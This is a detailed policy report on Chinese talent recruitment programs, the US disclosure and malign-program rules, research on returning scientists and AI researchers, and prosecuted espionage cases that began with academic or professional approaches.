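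According to the press release, China pledged to spend 15 percent of its gross domestic product, "more than $2 trillion," on improving human resources from 2008 to 2020. This can give the wrong impression, because the 15 percent was a target in China's 2010 national talent plan for investment in human capital, which covers education, health care and research throughout the country. The dollar figure also matches roughly a single year, since 15 percent of China's output over the whole period would be close to $19 trillion.

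The Thousand Talents Plan cost far less than the $2 trillion, which is not a recruitment budget. If each of its 7,000 recruits had received 1 million yuan in personal payments and 5 million in research money, the top of the usual range, the total would have been 42 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. That is 0.3 percent of $2 trillion. Chinese universities often added their own money, so the full cost was higher.

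### From disclosure to bans

The report recommended that agencies refuse grants to participants in foreign talent programs unless they fully disclosed the terms. Romney doubted that this would work, because "the bad guys will not disclose." He was probably right about determined thieves, but disclosure rules are more useful against scientists who accept a convenient second salary and have never had to explain it. The rules also make concealment easier to prosecute.

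The Energy Department had already announced a ban in February 2019. It barred the department's employees and contractors, including the staff of its national laboratories, from joining talent programs sponsored by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban did not cover university scientists with Energy Department grants.

In January 2021, days before leaving office, President Trump issued a memorandum on research security, NSPM-33. He directed the agencies that fund research to standardize what scientists must disclose and to require institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research money to set up research security programs covering subjects such as cybersecurity, foreign travel and export controls. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and spent much of the next four years writing instructions for it. Congress passed its general disclosure statute in the same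 month, so grant applicants soon had a legal duty to report foreign support and could expect clearer forms for doing so.

In 2020, Portman and Carper introduced a bill that would have made it a specific crime to knowingly hide foreign support on a federal grant application. Congress did not enact that offense, and prosecutors continued to rely on older laws against fraud and false statements.

### What makes a program "malign"

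The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, created the category of the malign foreign talent recruitment program. It barred agencies from funding projects whose key researchers belong to one, even if those researchers fully disclose their contracts.

The definition has two parts, and an arrangement must meet both. The first concerns its terms. The scientist must receive some benefit from a foreign government or an organization based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country. The benefit can be money, research funding, free travel, an honorary title or a promise of career advancement. In exchange, the scientist must do or accept at least one of these things:

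- transfer nonpublic information or intellectual property, without authorization, that belongs to a US organization or came from a federal grant;
- recruit students or researchers into the program;
- set up a laboratory or company, or take a job, in violation of the terms of a federal grant;
- remain in the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- do work that substantially duplicates a federal project or limits the scientist's capacity to carry it out;
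- apply for and win money from the foreign government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as the recipient;
- leave out a required acknowledgment of the American institution or federal funder;
- hide the arrangement from the American employer or federal funder;
- have a conflict of interest, or promise the same working time to two employers, in violation of the terms of a federal grant.

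Under the second part, the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other country the secretary of state adds) or an organization based in one. A program also qualifies if it is on a Defense Department list of programs, or if its sponsor is on the department's companion list of academic institutions.

Because the law covers any "program, position, or activity," a single professorship can qualify even if nobody calls it a talent program. Suppose the Ohio chemist takes a summer post in Wuhan and tells both her university and NIH. If her contract allows her to resign only in extraordinary circumstances, it probably meets the definition even though she disclosed it. She would also have to disclose the same contract with a university in Toronto, but it usually wouldn't meet the sponsor test.

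Other cases are harder to judge. A contract may require the foreign university's consent before a researcher can resign. Whether that amounts to being unable to quit depends on how readily the university consents, which an American research office cannot easily find out. A duty to supervise postdoctoral researchers is also different from a duty to recruit them into the program, although the same contract may not clearly separate the two.

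The act gives ordinary scientific exchange some protection. Agencies' policies on malign programs cannot prohibit scientists from giving scholarly talks, publishing uncontrolled research, advising foreign students or attending international conferences that involve an open and reciprocal exchange of information. The protection does not cover events that a listed institution or talent program funds, organizes or manages. An American can therefore attend a conference in Shanghai without joining a malign program, but it matters who is paying for it. The act also forbids agencies from applying the rules in ways that discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin.

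### Who the rules cover

Federal employees face a stricter rule than university scientists. The CHIPS and Science Act directed the White House to write guidelines barring research agency personnel from any foreign talent recruitment program. The ban applies regardless of the contract's terms or the country running the program, even if that country is an ally. The White House published the guidelines in February 2024, about a year after the legal deadline.

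| Rule | Whom it covers | What it bars |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department policy, 2019 | Department employees and contractors, including national laboratory staff | Talent programs sponsored by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| NSF policy, 2019 | NSF staff, including scientists serving there temporarily | Foreign government talent programs |
| CHIPS and Science Act, staff rule | Employees, contract staff and temporary appointees of federal research agencies, but not outside peer reviewers | Any foreign talent recruitment program |
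| CHIPS and Science Act, grant rule | Key researchers on federally funded projects, mostly at universities | Malign programs only |

Under the grant rule, each key researcher on a university's application must sign a statement that they are not in a malign program, and must repeat it every year while the grant lasts. The university must certify that it has told them about the rule. NSF began requiring the researchers' certifications in May 2024. A scientist who signs falsely can be prosecuted, and will find it harder than earlier defendants did to argue that the form was unclear.

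### The rules in 2026

Both the staff ban and the grant certification remained in effect in 2026. NIH adopted the government's common disclosure forms for applications due on or after January 25 of that year, more than six years after the Senate report criticized NIH and NSF for using different ones.

Much of the recent criticism is that the rules are still too weak. Stoff (2025), a former official who ran government programs analyzing China's acquisition of technology, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both the government and universities had failed to deal with the problem. A Hoover Institution advisory examines the limits of current US compliance rules and the difficulty of keeping up with changes in Chinese recruitment.

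The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* concentrates on the Defense Department. In the defense act for fiscal year 2019, Congress ordered the department to list foreign institutions and talent programs that threaten US research, and it added prohibitions in the act for 2025. The committee found that the department had listed only a small fraction of China's known talent programs. The department's 2023 list named six programs, one of them Russian, and omitted Qiming.

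A program's absence from the Defense Department's list has limited effect on grant eligibility, because the CHIPS and Science Act treats any program with forbidden terms as malign if its sponsor is in China. Naming more programs would mainly help universities, which find it easier to search for a name than to obtain and interpret a contract in Chinese.

The committee's other complaint is about collaboration that involves no job or contract. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. According to the committee, the department still allowed researchers it funds to work with those companies on fundamental research, the kind that scientists normally publish. Since 1985, federal policy has been to leave the results of such research unrestricted as far as possible. The 2019 Senate report had recommended considering some limited exceptions.

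The SAFE Research Act would have gone much further than those exceptions by denying federal science funding to researchers who had collaborated with certain Chinese institutions in the previous five years. The Ohio chemist could have lost her eligibility by writing a paper with a colleague at one of those institutions, even if she had never taken a foreign salary or hidden anything from her university. The House included the act in its version of the annual defense bill in 2025, but the final law left it out.

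## Who was recruited, and what the data show

In a sample of 501 of the Thousand Talents Plan's first 1,500 participants, about 275 people, or 55 percent, were academics or researchers who worked in China only part-time. *The Best are yet to Come* (Zweig, Kang and Wang, 2019) reports that 74.7 percent of the sample were academics or researchers, and that 73.5 percent of that group were part-time. Any entrepreneurs and other recruits who also worked part-time would raise the 55 percent figure. The National Academies cite the same sample but apply the 73.5 percent figure to all early recruits, which the original research does not support.

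The sample covers only people who had joined by the summer of 2011. The youth branch later chose more than 3,500 scientists for full-time jobs, close to half of the plan's 7,000 to 8,000 recruits. Even if everyone outside the youth branch worked part-time, part-timers cannot have been much more than half of the total.

China's leaders had hoped for full-time returnees but accepted shorter stays because too few people signed up, according to Zweig and colleagues. The education ministry had the same trouble with its Changjiang Scholars Program, which funds professorships. From 1998 to 2002, it appointed 488 full-time scholars and 43 part-time ones. After the ministry raised the part-time quota, it appointed 901 full-time and 615 part-time scholars from 2003 to 2011.

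Zweig and colleagues also tested whether the part-timers were better scientists. They collected CVs and publication records for participants in the Thousand Talents Plan, the Changjiang program and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Hundred Talents Plan. They compared the number of papers each person published, the prominence of the journals and the person's h-index. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Around 2012 and 2013, the full-time returnees were weaker researchers than those who had kept a post abroad. Differences between the jobs may explain some of the gap, since a professor who stays in Michigan probably has better-connected collaborators and fewer administrative duties than one who moves to Beijing.

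This gave US agencies another reason to worry more about part-time posts than about permanent departures. The part-time recruits, who could keep carrying knowledge to China, were often the stronger scientists and probably had the better American laboratories. But a part-time post could involve very little work. According to the National Academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped part-timers from its program around 2004 because too many accepted the award and then rarely appeared. A post like that took little of a professor's time away from her American university, though she still had to disclose it as a foreign appointment.

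### Who accepted the youth program's offers

*Has China’s Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), published in *Science*, examines the youth branch, often called Young Thousand Talents, in more detail. It covers scientists who received offers between 2011 and 2013, of whom 339 accepted and 73 refused, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Figures in *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, show that the two groups were quite different before the offer.

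| Before the offer | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Share with a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Output compared with early-career US scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

By these percentages, about 112 people in the study had a faculty post abroad, and 65 of them refused the offer. Of the 300 or so without one, only about 8 refused. The true difference may be smaller, because professors have web pages and are easier to trace than postdoctoral researchers. Still, the program seems to have appealed mainly to people who wanted a laboratory of their own and did not yet have one. Very few non-Chinese scientists took part, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

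Shi and colleagues matched each recruit with a scientist of similar education and early output who had stayed at a university abroad. Over the next seven years, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than their matches and 144 percent more as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. Some of the second gain comes from promotion, because the head of a group gets credit for papers that a postdoctoral researcher in the same group would not.

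Funding and team size explain much of the remaining difference. The recruits published 2.4 times as many last-authored papers as their peers, but 1.4 times as many once the researchers accounted for these two factors. The recruits did best in laboratory fields such as chemistry and showed no gain in mathematics or theoretical physics, where a scientist needs little equipment, as one would expect if they benefited from large grants and plentiful graduate students. The study did not test for stolen research, but it gives no reason to attribute their success to theft.

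Matching has limits, however, because two chemists with the same degrees and number of papers may differ in ambition, or in how well they know the Shanghai department that wants to hire them. Scientists who expected to do well in China had more reason to accept an offer.

### Counting everyone who went back

Most scientists who return to China are probably not in any study of talent program recruits. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), another brief from the Stanford center, summarizes an attempt to count returnees whether or not a program recruited them. The researchers used more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals from 2003 to 2022. They inferred each author's ethnicity from the name, and counted ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees when the institution listed on their papers changed from a foreign one to a Chinese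 one.

By this measure, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned in total, more than half of them from the United States. The growth is real, but the 2004 figure is probably too low because the records begin in 2003. A scientist who moved in 2004 would count only if she had published in one of these journals from abroad within the previous year or so. The method may also wrongly count Chinese Americans who move to China for the first time and some part-time professors who start using a Chinese address.

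The quality of returnees also rose. *Skilled flows and selectivity of Chinese scientists at global leading universities* found that from 1998 to 2006, returnees tended to be the weaker of the Chinese scientists who had studied abroad. The Stanford brief reports that between 2003 and 2022, the stronger half of US-based Chinese scientists became about 3 percentage points more likely to return, relative to the weaker half. Chemistry accounts for almost all of this change. Chemists who returned also outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, while life scientists who returned fell behind theirs.

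China gained from the returnees' collaborations with local scientists as well as from the returnees' own papers. After local scientists who already had foreign coauthors first collaborated with a returnee, their work was cited about 8 percent more at once and 15 percent more three years later. The researchers chose these scientists to separate the returnee's contribution from the general benefits of working internationally. A returnee can legally pass on a good deal, including how to run an experiment and what the editors of a leading journal want to see.

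### AI researchers

In October 2026 the New York Times reported on the movement of AI researchers between the United States and China. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, "only one in China made the opposite journey," according to The Straits Times' reprint, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's wire story, *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), described the one as a researcher who had moved from the United States to China. The study behind the figure did not measure how many Chinese researchers stay in the United States for each one who returns home.

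The ratio comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published that September. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI research conference, and used the country of each author's first degree as the author's origin. They found 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States for every researcher of American origin working in China. The ratio excludes researchers who took their first degree in China, earned a doctorate in the United States and then returned to China.

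The imbalance is partly due to the large number of Chinese AI researchers. People of Chinese origin made up 57 percent of the authors, and people of American origin made up 13 percent. Allowing for that, a Chinese-origin researcher was still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin researcher was to work in China.

The ratio fell to 46 to 1 in 2022, but the decline may not mean much. The figures imply that a sample of 10,000 included no more than about 60 people of American origin working in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so its ratio may have depended on a handful of people.

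In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Sheehan and Zhuang, also at Carnegie, counted who stayed and who left. Their random sample of papers from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 authors with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who left for China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so an employee of an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed.

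About 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates have historically stayed long term, so these AI researchers did not leave at an unusual rate. The ten who went to China include some very influential people. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI, and American startups now build products on its Kimi models.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, April 2025) seems at first to contradict this. It traced the careers of the 223 people listed as authors on the first five papers from DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company. Johnston and Zegart's 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

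The studies are compatible because they begin with different people. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and followed them forward, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written a Chinese company's papers and looked back at their careers. Most people who work for a company in Hangzhou live in China, wherever they trained, so the second sample is a poor measure of the overall rate of return. A survey of Chinese-born engineers at Google would be just as poor a measure, because nearly all of them would be living outside China. Johnston and Zegart also found that researchers who stayed longer in America were no more likely to remain there, but only 13 people in their data had spent five years or more in the country.

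More usefully, they found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. In the original study, only 24 percent of authors had any ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there. The Carnegie figures show a similar pattern. The share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who worked in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Ma and Yang attribute this to researchers staying in China. They are probably right, although the share would also rise if more people were returning after doctorates abroad.

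### How much the programs caused

Talent programs for scientists abroad could not have recruited the DeepSeek researchers who never left China. None of these studies gives a good estimate of how many of those who did go abroad would have returned without an offer. A good test would compare scientists who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one. If those who missed out moved to China at nearly the same rate, the program would have made little difference to where people lived.

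The growth in returnees coincided with the talent programs, but much else changed at the same time. China's spending on research and development rose from 3 percent of the American level in 1997 to 45 percent in 2015, according to Zweig and colleagues. A young chemist in 2015 would have found far more good laboratories in China than her adviser had, with or without a Thousand Talents award. Chinese companies now also offer frontier AI work, which was hard to find in China ten years ago.

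Money alone did not bring back the best people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences paid more than the Changjiang program but attracted weaker returnees, which Zweig and colleagues blame on resistance to reform inside the academy. Universities with reforming presidents attracted better scientists.

American policy, like Chinese money, encouraged Chinese researchers to work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa restrictions from 2018 on that left Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Ma and Yang cite tighter visa rules, especially for graduate students in science and engineering, as a likely reason that more Chinese researchers are staying in China. These policies seem to have mostly affected people who had not yet come to the United States, since the great majority of AI researchers already established there stayed.

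Among recent doctoral graduates, however, departures have increased. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. By 2023 the figure was about 83 percent. The talent programs, better Chinese laboratories and American restrictions may all have contributed to the decline.

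The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) reports that dozens of scientists moved to China in the first half of 2026, and that they cited insufficient funding and the difficulty Chinese academics have in leading projects in the West. One of the ten, Omar Yaghi, is not Chinese. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2025 and joined Tsinghua University to lead a research center. People who have just moved may have reasons to flatter their new hosts, and ten cases selected by a newspaper cannot show which motive is most common.

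The programs probably had a larger effect on part-time work than on migration. A scientist can return to China without government encouragement, but she can't spend two months a year as a professor in Wuhan unless someone there creates the post. Some universities would have created such posts with their own money, but national funding surely led to more of them.

### What the records leave out

Researchers build these datasets from scientists' published papers and online CVs. The data are good for estimating how many people moved and how productive they were, but nearly useless for detecting the theft of secrets, because publication databases do not record it.

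Counts of returnees also miss knowledge that reaches China without anyone moving. *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science* (Xie and Freeman, 2020) found that papers by Chinese researchers abroad and papers from China were especially likely to cite each other, and concluded that this helped China catch up between 2000 and 2015. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou) argues that China may sometimes gain more from a scientist who stays abroad than from one who returns. If this is right, a low rate of return is less reassuring than it looks, although much of the knowledge China gains this way is published science that anyone may read.

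Hidden part-time work is the hardest to count. The roughly 275 part-time academics in the Thousand Talents sample were on record in China as participants, but their American employers may or may not have known. Finding out how many had concealed the job would require checking the list against the disclosure forms held by each person's university and funders. Outside researchers cannot do this because the forms are confidential.

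## Espionage cases that began with an academic or professional approach

Court records, unlike publication records, can sometimes show who passed secrets to an intelligence service. The prosecution of Xu Yanjun produced the fullest account of a Chinese intelligence officer at work. Xu joined the Ministry of State Security in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology.

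### The engineer who lectured in Nanjing

From 2013 to 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited aviation experts from foreign companies to lecture in China, usually choosing people with some connection to the country. They paid the speakers a fee and covered their travel costs, Judge Davis explained for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Xu* (2024). Xu introduced himself as Qu Hui, an official of a science association in Jiangsu.

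The engineers these speakers met were real specialists from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Before a visit, they met Xu to go over the technology he wanted. After talking with the visitor, they assessed what the information was worth and what to ask for next. Sometimes ministry officers took a guest to dinner while others copied or hacked the computer in the guest's hotel room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

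In March 2017, David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer in Cincinnati, received a LinkedIn message from Chen Feng, who said he headed the Nanjing university's international exchange office. Zheng specialized in composite jet-engine fan blades, which gave GE a large advantage over its competitors. Chen offered to cover his travel costs, and Zheng agreed to lecture while visiting family in China. He warned Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, and before meeting Xu, he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his personal computer without permission.

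In May, Chen asked Zheng to concentrate on highly technical topics, including how GE designed and manufactured with its composite material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). Zheng gave the lecture on June 2 and included details of GE engines. Xu, still using his false name, had meals with him before and after the talk. Zheng received $3,500 for the lecture and his expenses, and Xu invited him to come back.

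The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on, the FBI controlled his side of the correspondence.

Xu's requests grew quickly. In January 2018 he asked for information on system specifications and the design process, and GE helped the FBI send him a two-page document with a warning that it was proprietary. On February 4, Xu sent a list of questions about fan blades. When Zheng's side answered that some involved GE's commercial secrets, Xu said they could discuss those in person. The next day he asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work laptop and explained how to make one. On February 28 he asked Zheng to bring the laptop to Europe, but said there was no need to rush because "this won't be the last time." In March he told Zheng to download more data.

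Xu did not know that the FBI was answering him, so the messages are good evidence of what he wanted. They are weaker evidence of how far an engineer would have gone without the FBI's involvement, because the FBI had reason to keep the replies encouraging. Before the FBI stepped in, Zheng had given one lecture and copied five files.

Zheng, who had told Xu that GE was sending him to Europe, insisted on meeting in Belgium. Xu suggested a coffee shop where other GE employees would not see them. In April 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu at the FBI's request. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes, and investigators found photographs of Zheng's family.

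Belgium extradited Xu, and in November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. A year later, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2024. The sentence depended partly on the loss Xu had intended to cause, which the judge estimated at about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese competitor would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year.

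James Olson, a retired CIA counterintelligence chief, testified at the trial that all intelligence services recruit spies through the same steps, and that Xu's conduct toward Zheng fit them. Olson was a prosecution witness and had learned the steps in American intelligence, but the messages support his account well.

### A student, a former CIA officer and a doctoral candidate

Xu also handled Ji Chaoqun, the ministry's student recruit in Chicago. Xu registered him as an overseas agent in January 2014 and gave him the names of at least nine people in the United States. Ji sent back background reports on them. The people named included Chinese engineers and scientists working in the United States, some for defense contractors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years in Prison*. Someone could therefore be on Xu's list without having met a Chinese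 official.

In 2016, Ji enlisted in the Army Reserve and hid his contact with the ministry. Two years later he told an undercover agent posing as a ministry representative that he hoped to get citizenship and a security clearance, and then a job at the CIA, the FBI or NASA. He received eight years in prison. Fox News reported that President Biden granted clemency to both Ji and Xu on November 22, 2024, in an exchange that freed three Americans held in China.

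Kevin Mallory was a former CIA case officer who spoke fluent Mandarin. He had left government service in 2012 and was running a struggling consulting business. In February 2017 a Chinese recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former CIA officer gets 20 years in prison* (2019). After several phone interviews, the recruiter introduced him to a client, Michael Yang, who said he worked for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences.

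The academy is a genuine and well-regarded think tank. In an FBI affidavit, Green (2017, *Criminal Complaint*) stated that officers of the ministry's Shanghai bureau had used the academy as cover and that the bureau used some academy employees to spot and assess targets. Checking that the academy existed would therefore not have helped Mallory. Still, most American visitors presumably meet ordinary scholars there.

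Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April, and received $25,000 in all. He said he began with two short, unclassified papers on US policy. Yang gave him a phone for secret messages, and Mallory used it to send at least two classified documents. He had prepared at least five to send, including one with details identifying people who had secretly helped the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*.

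In April, customs officers in Chicago found $16,500 in Mallory's bags after he declared that he was carrying no more than $10,000. He had already asked former colleagues to put him in touch with a particular department of their agency, and he now tried again. In May he told the FBI that he believed the Shanghai men were intelligence officers, and showed agents the phone. It still held messages that he thought had disappeared, including one in which he told Yang that "my object is to be paid for." A jury convicted him in 2018, and he was sentenced to 20 years.

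Training did not protect Mallory from recruitment. He said his own experience made Chinese spying methods easy to recognize, and he concluded early on that Yang was an intelligence officer. A briefing on how to spot a recruiter can help someone who would refuse an open request to spy, but it does little to stop someone who understands the request and needs the money.

The case of Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, most resembles recruitment at a conference. In 2015 Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, gave a talk in Beijing on politics in Southeast Asia. Afterward, people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. Yeo came to understand that at least four of them worked for Chinese intelligence, and he continued working with them. These facts come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo accepted as true when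 he pleaded guilty.

Yeo's handlers first asked about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. At a meeting in a Chinese hotel room, one of them told him to collect nonpublic information about the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war. In 2018, on instructions, he set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs. He received more than 400 résumés, and he said 90 percent came from American military and government personnel with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site, which kept suggesting new contacts. His handlers told him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, had money troubles or had children to support.

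Yeo persuaded several Americans to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. One was a civilian with financial problems who worked on the F-35B fighter. Another was an Army officer at the Pentagon, who had confided that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatized him. Yeo paid at least $2,000 into the officer's wife's bank account for a report on how the American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo flew back to the United States in November 2019 planning to ask the officer for classified information, but was arrested after landing. Yeo was sentenced to 14 months in prison.

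### Cases and warnings in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, federal agents arrested John Rogers, a former senior adviser at the Federal Reserve, on a charge of conspiring to steal the central bank's trade secrets for China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*. Prosecutors alleged that he had conspired with Chinese operatives who posed as graduate students. In February 2026, a jury acquitted Rogers of conspiracy and convicted him only of making a false statement to investigators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026).

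A judge sentenced Rogers to 38 months that July. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said in the Justice Department's announcement that he had spent years "secretly funneling" information to Chinese spies, which goes further than the verdict. The jurors may have believed that Rogers shared restricted information but doubted that he had conspired to steal trade secrets.

Most of the recent official warnings concern online approaches. On June 3, 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin about fake recruiters working for China's military intelligence services. According to the bulletin, these recruiters advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information, hold any interviews by video or phone, and ask for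 a trial report on a subject such as China's foreign relations. They then say the client needs more privileged information, and usually move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

The bulletin lists academics and think-tank employees among the targets because they may have indirect access to government information. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports thousands of these advertisements.

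A week later, US authorities seized 13 websites belonging to fake consulting companies. The operators had started building them in November 2023, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, FBI Disable 13 Websites Backed by Suspected Chinese Agents*. They had paid for reports and pressed applicants for "insider" information. They denied working for any foreign government, and prosecutors could seize the sites without proving otherwise at a trial. But the companies closely resembled Yeo's, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* that, according to prosecutors, some officials sold sensitive information.

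The websites sought former officials as well as current ones. People who have recently lost government jobs are attractive targets because they still have the knowledge they gained at work and may urgently need money. But not every approach to them is espionage. The 2025 offer of careers in Shenzhen to dismissed NIH researchers, for example, appeared to be open hiring.

### What recurs

| Case | First contact | Cover | Payment | Information sought | Who noticed | Outcome |
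|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun and David Zheng | LinkedIn, 2017 | University lecture, science association | $3,500 | GE fan-blade technology | FBI, after the trip | Xu: 20 years, clemency in 2024. Zheng: no charges |
| Ji Chaoqun | In China, before his studies | Student, later Army reservist | No figure in the Justice Department announcements | Background on at least nine people | Federal investigators, who used an undercover agent | 8 years, clemency in 2024 |
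| Kevin Mallory | LinkedIn, 2017 | Shanghai think tank | $25,000 | Classified US documents | Customs officers found cash; he later spoke to the FBI | 20 years |
| Dickson Yeo | After a talk in Beijing, 2015 | Think tanks, then his own fake consultancy | About $1,000 to $2,000 or more per report to Americans | Nonpublic US political and military information | US law enforcement, at the airport | 14 months |
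| Fake consulting websites | Job advertisements, from 2023 | Consulting companies | "Relatively large" sums per report | Inside government information | FBI | 13 sites seized in 2026 |

The most consistent feature of these cases is a small paid task that looks legitimate. Zheng gave a lecture, Mallory wrote policy papers, and Yeo's contacts wrote reports for imaginary clients. Each task gave the recruiter a sample of what the person knew and a reason to send money. The requests became improper only later, after the person had accepted a payment and might have found it awkward to tell an employer.

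Private follow-up is nearly as common. Xu invited Zheng to meals and later arranged to meet him away from his colleagues. Mallory got a special phone, and the fake recruiters of 2026 moved applicants to encrypted apps. A clearer warning sign is a recruiter who wants to hide the contact from the target's employer, as Xu did when he discouraged Zheng from using his GE email.

Travel to China mattered in the older cases, but the online schemes don't require it. Green stated that Chinese services prefer to meet their sources in China and often pay for the trip. Zheng was visiting family, and Mallory told customs officers that his April trip was partly a father-son vacation, but the travelers had no colleague or employer who knew about the meetings.

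Financial need was important for Mallory and for two of the three Americans described in Yeo's case. It does not appear in the indictment's account of Zheng, who may simply have enjoyed being asked to speak about his work.

None of these cases began in an official meeting between governments, which is some reassurance about such meetings. Yeo's came closest, since he met his recruiters after giving a public talk in Beijing, but he spoke as a foreign student and not as a member of a delegation.

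How reassuring the known cases are depends partly on which kinds of cases come to light. Online recruiters leave messages and payment records, many of them held by American companies that must comply with court orders. An intelligence officer who met a scientist at an official dinner, waited two years and then wrote from a private address would leave much less evidence. Investigators also catch careless people more often than careful ones. Mallory, for example, carried undeclared cash through an airport, then gave the FBI a phone that contained his messages.

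Failed approaches are even harder to count than successful ones. Of the more than 400 people who sent Yeo their résumés, the statement of offense describes only one who wrote a report for him. The statement gives examples rather than a full list, but most applicants probably sold him nothing. Some of Xu's other guests must have given a lecture, collected their expenses and never heard from him again. Such people rarely appear in prosecutions, so court cases are a good guide to how recruitment works but can't be used to reliably estimate how often it succeeds.

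### China's fears about its own scientists

The Chinese government has called espionage accusations like those in the Five Eyes bulletin "pure fabrication and malicious slander," according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). China also gives its own citizens very similar warnings. In August 2023, the Ministry of State Security said that the CIA had recruited an employee of a Chinese military contractor while he was studying in Italy. According to the ministry, an American embassy official befriended him over dinners and trips to the opera before asking for military secrets. Two of the Americans freed in the 2024 exchange, Kai Li and John Leung, had been imprisoned in China on espionage charges, according to Tucker, Madhani and Lee (2024), in *3 Americans held for years in China have been released*. The US government considered both wrongfully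 detained. China said that at least three citizens it got back had been held for "political purposes," the Associated Press (2024) reported. Early in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Such restrictions may protect Chinese secrets, but they also make it more likely that Americans who want to meet Chinese researchers will have to go to China, where Chinese intelligence officers prefer to work.

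## The China Initiative's prosecutions and their outcomes

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on November 1, 2018. An indictment charging a Chinese state-owned company and a Taiwanese technology firm with stealing trade secrets was announced the same day, according to VOA's *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage* (2018). Prosecutors accused the two companies, Fujian Jinhua and United Microelectronics, of taking memory-chip designs from Micron, an American manufacturer. United Microelectronics pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

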